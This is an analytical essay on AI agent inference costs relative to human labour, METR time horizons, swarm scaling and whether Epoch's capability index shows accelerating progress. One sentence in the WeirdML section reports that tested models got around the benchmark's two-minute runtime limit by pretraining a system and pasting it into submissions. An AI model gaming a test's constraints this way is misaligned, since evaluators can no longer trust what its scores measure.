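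Ord defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people on price for the longest tasks they can manage, and METR's trend increasingly describes tasks that would be too expensive to give to an agent.

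METR told Ord that he couldn't answer the question from its total spending. It runs agents until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point, to find the best performance at any cost. Ord instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5, which plots time horizon against money spent for several models on logarithmic axes.

On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The hourly cost falls where a model's curve is steeper than that, because a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and it rises where the curve is flatter. The hourly cost is lowest where the slope is 1, which Ord calls the sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where the slope has dropped to a tenth and a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

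The human software engineers on the chart cost at best $120 an hour. These are Ord's readings for the agents:

| Model | Where on its curve | Cost per human hour | Share of $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
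| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

At its full horizon, o3 cost about $525 per attempt on a task a person would do for $180, and half the attempts failed.

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called the correlation at the sweet spot weak but clear. He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

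The trend depends heavily on OpenAI's models, whose prices METR had estimated from o1's. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. At a fifth of the estimated price, GPT-5's two-hour tasks would cost $24 an hour instead of $120. Grok 4 is an exception to the trend, with a longer horizon than o3's but a sweet spot as cheap as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model from the year before. Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, but he asked METR to do both.

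### A bigger job or a bigger share

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that rising inference costs partly reflect bigger jobs, so the number to watch is the agent's cost as a share of a person's. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour:

| Task | Cost of a person | Cost of the agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
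| 8 hours | $800 | $400 | 50% |

The first two agents are equally efficient, although one costs eight times as much to run. The third costs 80 times as much as the first because its job is 8 times as large and its cost is 10 times as large a share of the human price.

Greenblatt would count only the factor of 10 as inference scaling. A developer can't repeat that increase many times, because one more doubling would raise the agent's cost to a person's. The factor of 8 has no such limit. If horizons keep growing while the agent's cost stays a constant share of a person's, an agent could spend $4,000 on an 800-hour project and still be as good value as the one that spent $5.

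An agent that often fails has to be much cheaper than a person to be worth using. Suppose a buyer lets the agent try first, then pays a person to redo the failures. If the agent costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p, and the person costs w, the average cost per task is c + (1 − p)w, which is less than w only if c/w is below p. An agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so an attempt has to cost less than half of what the person does to save money, and the $400 attempt in the table only breaks even. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking the agent's answers.

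Greenblatt suspected that the gains of 2025 had mostly come from doing longer tasks at about the same share of human cost. He thought there were exceptions, including the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had probably made good use of a much larger share. He gave no measurements for either claim.

### What METR's curves measure

Greenblatt's illustration showed each new model beating the last at every budget. Ord replied that METR's data didn't look like that. On a later METR chart, which includes more models and counts tokens instead of dollars, the curves of several OpenAI models cross. For example, Ord found that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets. Extra reinforcement learning had apparently given the newer models longer horizons at high budgets but shorter ones at low budgets.

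Ord also pointed out that some curves start much steeper than Greenblatt had assumed. By eye, some had slopes of 5 or more, so doubling the budget would make the horizon at least 32 times as long. That helps Greenblatt's case, because the hourly cost then falls quickly at first. But even when a new model beat the old one at every budget, its sweet spot could still have a higher hourly cost, and Ord wasn't sure how to interpret that.

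Greenblatt replied that METR's curves, like AISI's, come from cutting long runs short, so they don't show the best an agent can do at each budget. An agent that leaves an essential part of the job until its budget has nearly run out gets no credit at smaller budgets, even if it could have finished sooner when told to. He gave GPT-5 as an example, and Ord agreed this was a good point.

This probably explains part of both oddities. A curve that stays near zero until agents start submitting finished work and then rises sharply will look very steep. And if newer models spread their work over longer runs, their curves will fall below an older model's at small budgets, whether or not they are worse there.

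### What each successful run cost

METR's public data include token counts for most runs, so anyone can estimate what an individual task cost without using these curves. One way is to take each model's successful runs on tasks close to its horizon, price the tokens at list rates, and divide by the cost of a person doing the same task. For leading models in early 2026, this ratio is typically about 3%, and it has not trended upward as horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

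Ord's figures are so much higher mainly because of how a spending limit affects the horizon. Suppose an agent spends $1 per human hour on every task it solves, and solves half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A $2 limit would turn the eight-hour successes into failures, and because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, those failures would pull the fitted horizon below two hours. Keeping the full two-hour horizon requires a limit of at least $8. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 per hour, although the agent spent only $1 per human hour on each task it solved.

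GPT-5 showed the same pattern. It typically spent $1.29 on each one- to two-hour task it solved, but it reached a horizon in that range only with a limit above $10 per task. As the limit rose above $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from solving tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Dividing the limit by the horizon overstated the typical hourly cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies so much could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

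A further check is to count a run as a success only if it costs less than some fraction of the human price. The chance of an affordable success on a task of a given length is

P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which this is at least 50%. From 2024 on, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human price, a thirty-second of it, or nothing at all. The tighter limits excluded some models entirely, but enough cheap ones remained to keep the trend going.

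A person at $120 an hour costs $240 for a two-hour task, and 1/32 of that is $7.50. If the time horizon doubled every three months for a year, it would reach 32 hours, and the same limit would allow $120. The dollar cost grows 16-fold but stays the same share of the human cost, which is the pattern Greenblatt described.

The 3% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out failures and because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Suppose a failed attempt costs ten times as much as a successful one. At the horizon there is one failure for every success, so each success would still cost only about 33% of the human price. METR also ran its models with different software around them, which makes comparisons between any two models rough, but only a manyfold difference could hide a steep trend.

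Model costs therefore don't seem to have risen as a share of human cost as horizons lengthened. The first reasoning models are a partial exception. At the task length where models succeed 80% of the time, o1-preview and o1 cost a noticeably larger share of the human cost than the other models did, and counting failures raises the share most for those two and o3. One would expect this if early reasoning models carried a large cost premium that their successors eliminated.

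In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of higher spending, since a benchmark that ignores cost won't show that costs are exploding. Even then, the price of a particular job falls after an agent first manages it. Epoch AI notes that Ord's analysis couldn't show this decline because it covered only models that were among the best available at release. In Epoch AI's example, copying a complex web application could cost $50,000 when an AI first manages it and $500 two years later, if costs fall at the fastest rate Epoch AI considers likely.

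Few comparable figures exist for the models of late 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter on AI research, gives costs for SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in partly automated science laboratories. The earlier Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% of them at $46.31 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% at $40.61, so the cost per success fell from about $152 to $90. Without knowing what people would charge for these tasks, we can't calculate the models' cost as a share of human cost, but the higher score didn't come from spending more per task.

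### Ten times the tokens against ten times the hours

METR measures the size of a job by the time a person needs to do it, so by definition a person given ten times as long can do a job about ten times as big. The closer a model comes to the same return on extra tokens, the more a developer could gain by letting the agent's cost rise relative to a person's.

Ord's readings for GPT-5 imply a poor return on extra spending. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, and a two-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240. Spending 25 times as much made the horizon 2.7 times longer, so at that rate ten times the money would roughly double it. Greenblatt had similarly guessed that, for tasks with answers that are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the length of task an agent could do beyond the range where its costs grow in line with a person's.

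The return was better in AISI's cybersecurity tests, where 20 times the tokens let the best models reliably do tasks 7 times as long. That is about 4.5 times the length for ten times the tokens. The models were newer than GPT-5, but the tasks and the required success rate also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to progress. Both estimates also depend on spending limits and share the problems those limits cause.

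Together they give a rough idea of how much higher spending could lengthen horizons. If a developer raised the share from 3% to 100% of the human price, about a 33-fold increase, the horizon would become 2.9 times longer at GPT-5's rate and 9.7 times longer at the rate from the cybersecurity tasks. If horizons double every three months, that is between 5 and 10 months of progress, and a developer can make this increase only once. Most of the growth in horizons from a few seconds to several hours must therefore have come from something other than higher spending.

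The returns to extra tokens may be improving. Ord's saturation points require every curve to flatten, as the curves in METR's 2025 data did. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when given much more compute per task than they used in training. METR would have trouble finding a plateau for such a model, and the model's horizon would depend more on how much an evaluator was willing to spend. Tillman expects further gains from better handling of long histories and from using many agents together.

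### Many agents on one task

Developers can also spend more by having several agents work on a task at the same time. Ord's 2026 essay *Swarm Scaling* calls these groups swarms and treats them as a new form of inference scaling. In results that Clark quotes, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

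Ord describes the loss with an exponent, λ. A swarm of N agents performs like one agent with N^λ times as many tokens as each member of the swarm uses. In the four-agent case 4^λ is 2, so λ is 0.5. Ord's range is that ten agents are worth 3 to 5 times the tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If λ stays the same for larger swarms, the cost of haste grows quickly:

| Agents | How much sooner they finish | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
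|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3–5× | 2–3.3× |
| 100 | 9–25× | 4–11× |
| 1,000 | 27–125× | 8–37× |

If one agent could do a job for 5% of the human price, ten agents would cost 10% to 17% of that price, and a thousand would cost 40% to 185%. This is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, since the cost rises as a share of the human price while the job stays the same size. The extra cost may still be worth paying when time matters. Teams of people also lose efficiency as they grow, so a fair comparison for a large swarm would be a human team working to the same deadline, which costs more than one person working alone.

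Swarms might do better relative to single agents on very long jobs. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can read about a million tokens at once. A single agent that goes past such a limit has to summarise its earlier work, and he guesses that its returns to further thinking then drop somewhat. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens each would stay under the limit, but they would have to send each other summaries, which loses information in much the same way. The existing data on swarms come from shorter chains of thought, so they don't show which loss is worse.

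Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reads the experiments as showing that extra agents mostly let a group solve more problems in less time, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there is less data than he would like. He also cites figures from OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, so tokens per experiment grew 78-fold. Some of the tokens surely went to other work, and the experiments may have become larger. Still, if agents' cost stays a stable share of human cost on METR's tasks, that doesn't guarantee the same inside a company that can use as many tokens as it likes.

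## Whether capability scores broke from their trend over time

A break in AI's rate of progress is hard to detect on a single benchmark, because early models score near 0% on many benchmarks and later models near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks into one scale and covers models from 2023 on. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The rate for reasoning models was still 14 points a year in November, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

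### How the index works

Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and about 35 on the machine-learning test WeirdML (slope 0.08). A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, because overlapping results place models and benchmarks on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

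### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI calculated its rates by fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models, using only models that set a record on release.

| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| February 27, 2025 | 135.5 | 143.8 | 8.3 |
| June 9, 2026 | 143.7 (extended) | 161.9 | 18.2 |

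The initial gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, and the gap in June 2026 equals almost three years. About a quarter of the later gap comes from the initial jump, and the rest comes from the steeper slope.

A one-time increase in tokens per answer could produce the jump, but progress would then return to its old rate. Spending could explain the steeper slope only if companies kept raising it, which they did, according to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of what each record-setting model cost to run.

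Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions. The Pro version scored less than half a point higher for o3 and GPT-5, about 2 points higher for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points higher for GPT-5.5. These differences suggest that extra computation added more over time, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Refitting the line without the five Pro versions only lowers its slope from 14.2 to about 13.2 points a year. The refitted line still doesn't show the trend at low levels of computation, because the standard versions also appear at their best thinking settings.

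The non-reasoning models don't follow their own trend line very closely. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the record rose by only 2.6 points. It then rose by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so these rates are rough. But if the change is real, something other than long chains of thought was already speeding up progress.

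An earlier Epoch AI analysis also dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. It estimated that scores rose by about 8 points per year before that date and 15 per year after it. The early date may partly reflect the method. A fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' higher level, and the two lines in the table would cross in about February 2024.

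### Testing the curves on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more carefully, using four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML

It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with one possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could steepen smoothly, and the fastest-growing of them would reach infinity at a finite date.

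Flexible curves fit past data well even when they predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping individual observations changed which curve performed best, and tried four ways of selecting and spacing the data.

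Across the first three measures, the pair of separate lines did best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden break in the trend when reasoning models arrived.

These three measures also overlap. The ECI includes most of the mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons as well. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

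How much time horizons accelerated depends on the tasks used to measure them. In its new estimates from January, METR (2026) used 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

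Time horizons grew faster after 2024 with both the old and new tasks. But the update alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising the one for GPT-5. The estimate since 2019 with the new tasks reuses old results for the earliest models. The newest results are also less certain, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

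### The test that showed no acceleration

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. *WeirdML* gives models 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as identifying a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. The model writes a program, which has two minutes to run on one graphics chip. It then receives the program's output and accuracy and can try again, up to five submissions in all, and its best submission counts. The model can't use outside tools or explore the data between submissions.

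If reasoning models pulled ahead by using more compute in long sessions of running code and fixing errors, a test that rules out such sessions should show less acceleration. *Agentic WeirdML* measured how much the restrictions lowered two recent models' scores. It gave them the same problems with a coding environment and up to 20 million tokens per problem, but still only five scored submissions.

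| Model | Standard score | Score with tools | Standard cost per problem | Cost with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% | $2.60 | $5.30 |

These gains equal about 10 and 4 ECI points at Epoch AI's slope for WeirdML, or roughly nine and three months of progress at the recent rate. On four or five of the problems, each model used some of the extra computation to get around the two-minute limit, by training a system in advance and pasting the result into its submission. These results show that restrictions can hold down scores, but restrictions would flatten the trend only if older models had less to gain from tools, and *Agentic WeirdML* didn't test any older models.

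WeirdML also doesn't limit thinking tokens, so reasoning models could think for as long as their settings allowed before each submission, and their costs could rise. If longer thinking alone had caused the break on the other measures, a break should have appeared on WeirdML too. Its results therefore fit an explanation based on spending with tools better than one based on spending in general.

The data may also be too sparse to show a break. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similarly steady trend, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months, but only three models in that series came before o1-preview, and language models estimated the human completion times. The horizon reached 6.2 hours with o1-preview, three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier, and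 the record then rose by only about a third over the next seven months. This could be a real jump followed by a pause, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. This would explain the difference even if inference spending played no role. WeirdML's small early sample makes it hard to choose between the explanations, so its steady trend is only modest evidence that spending caused the break elsewhere.

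### Causes that arrived together

Within a few months, companies scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and released models that produced thinking tokens. Epoch AI uses the label "reasoning model" for all three changes together, so its two trend lines can't separate their effects on capability scores.

None of the four measures holds cost fixed. For the ECI, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across the model's thinking settings. METR checks that agents had enough tokens for their tasks. The mathematics index has no common spending limit, and WeirdML limits the number of submissions but not the money spent on each one.

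Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models to serve as a control group. The trend lines for the two groups overlap for less than six months, and any comparison after that depends on extending the non-reasoning line.

The jump also appears between related models with and without long reasoning, so it isn't just a result of how Epoch AI drew the trend lines. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above V3, the model it was built on. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 5.7 points above the ordinary version released that month. Both differences are slightly larger than the 4.7-point gap between the lines. But the reasoning versions also write much longer answers, so these pairs don't separate the effect of training from that of extra inference compute either.

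### What a cost-adjusted index would need

An index could hold cost fixed by treating each model at each budget as a separate entry. GPT-5 would have one capability score at one cent per question and another at one dollar. The trend at a one-cent limit would follow the best entry available at that price on each date.

Accounting for inference compute would require the full cost of each benchmark result, including thinking tokens and failed attempts. Published prices can't simply be attached to existing ECI scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's ECI of 156.2 reflects its best results at any setting, while its price in Roodman and Bye's example is only the cost of matching one score on GPQA Diamond.

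The index would also need several limits on inference compute, because AISI found that progress on cybersecurity tasks looked faster with a larger token limit. Older models would need a fair way to use large compute budgets, such as repeated sampling. The testing procedure would need to be consistent, since McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores depend on the budget and the procedure as well as the model. The index would also need results from enough models released before o1, which get harder to obtain every year. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models for the new task set, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

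Existing data only partly address whether scores at a fixed cost broke from their trend. *WeirdML* plots the best accuracy at each cost every six months from July 2023 to July 2025, and the cost of reaching a given accuracy halved roughly every two months. It doesn't test whether progress at a fixed cost sped up. For agents, data on time horizons with spending limited to a fixed share of human cost start in 2024, too late to show a break.

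Gundlach and colleagues provide the best basis for a rough correction. They found that progress at a fixed price, measured in the log-odds of the score, was 52% as fast as unadjusted progress on GPQA Diamond, 85% as fast on mock AIME and 82% as fast on SWE-bench Verified. Applying those ratios to the ECI's gain of 14 points a year gives 7 points a year if GPQA Diamond is typical, and 11 or 12 if the other two benchmarks are.

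The old rate of 6 points a year needs a similar correction, probably in the other direction. GPT-4 Turbo was much cheaper per token than GPT-4, so early progress at a constant price was probably faster than that. GPT-4.5 reversed this pattern at the end of the period, and was so expensive that *WeirdML* ran it only twice per problem. Little or none of the acceleration remains after accounting for cost if GPQA is typical, but much of it remains if mathematics and programming are. The shares come from three benchmarks and a different set of models, so they only show how much the answer could vary.

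### Whether a point always means the same amount

A more basic objection is that the ECI may not have real units, in which case a steeper line need not mean faster progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to IQ, where nobody can say whether going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 130 to 145. The ECI's formula makes its points equal by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

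Lewis also suggests a way the index itself could have created the break. In 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The index may have shifted from measuring general ability towards what reasoning models do well.

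METR's horizons could have a similar problem because they combine short software actions with much longer tasks. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 11% to 35%, an improvement almost twice as large in log-odds. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up when models start completing the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that METR's trend bends at about that point. WeirdML keeps the same tasks throughout, so its straight trend also fits this explanation.

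Epoch AI accepts that the absolute slope of the ECI means nothing, but maintains that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress, because ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This reply relies on the assumption Lewis disputes. However, Lewis concedes that a different S-curve would leave the broad pattern much the same, so the choice of formula alone is unlikely to explain a doubling of the slope.

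The changing mix of benchmarks is harder to rule out. Lewis calls the evidence for it far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes even if the index measured capability correctly. A natural check would be to recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, but Lewis didn't try this, expecting the remaining data to be too sparse to give a clear answer.

The jump can be measured without assuming that a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's list scored higher until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. That lead depends only on the models' ranking, so stretching the scale can't change it, though a different mix of benchmarks could. The jump is better supported than the change in slope, which can't be checked this way.

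Price records showed little sign of a break when o1 appeared. They also avoid the problem of unequal points, because they only require knowing whether a model reached a given score.
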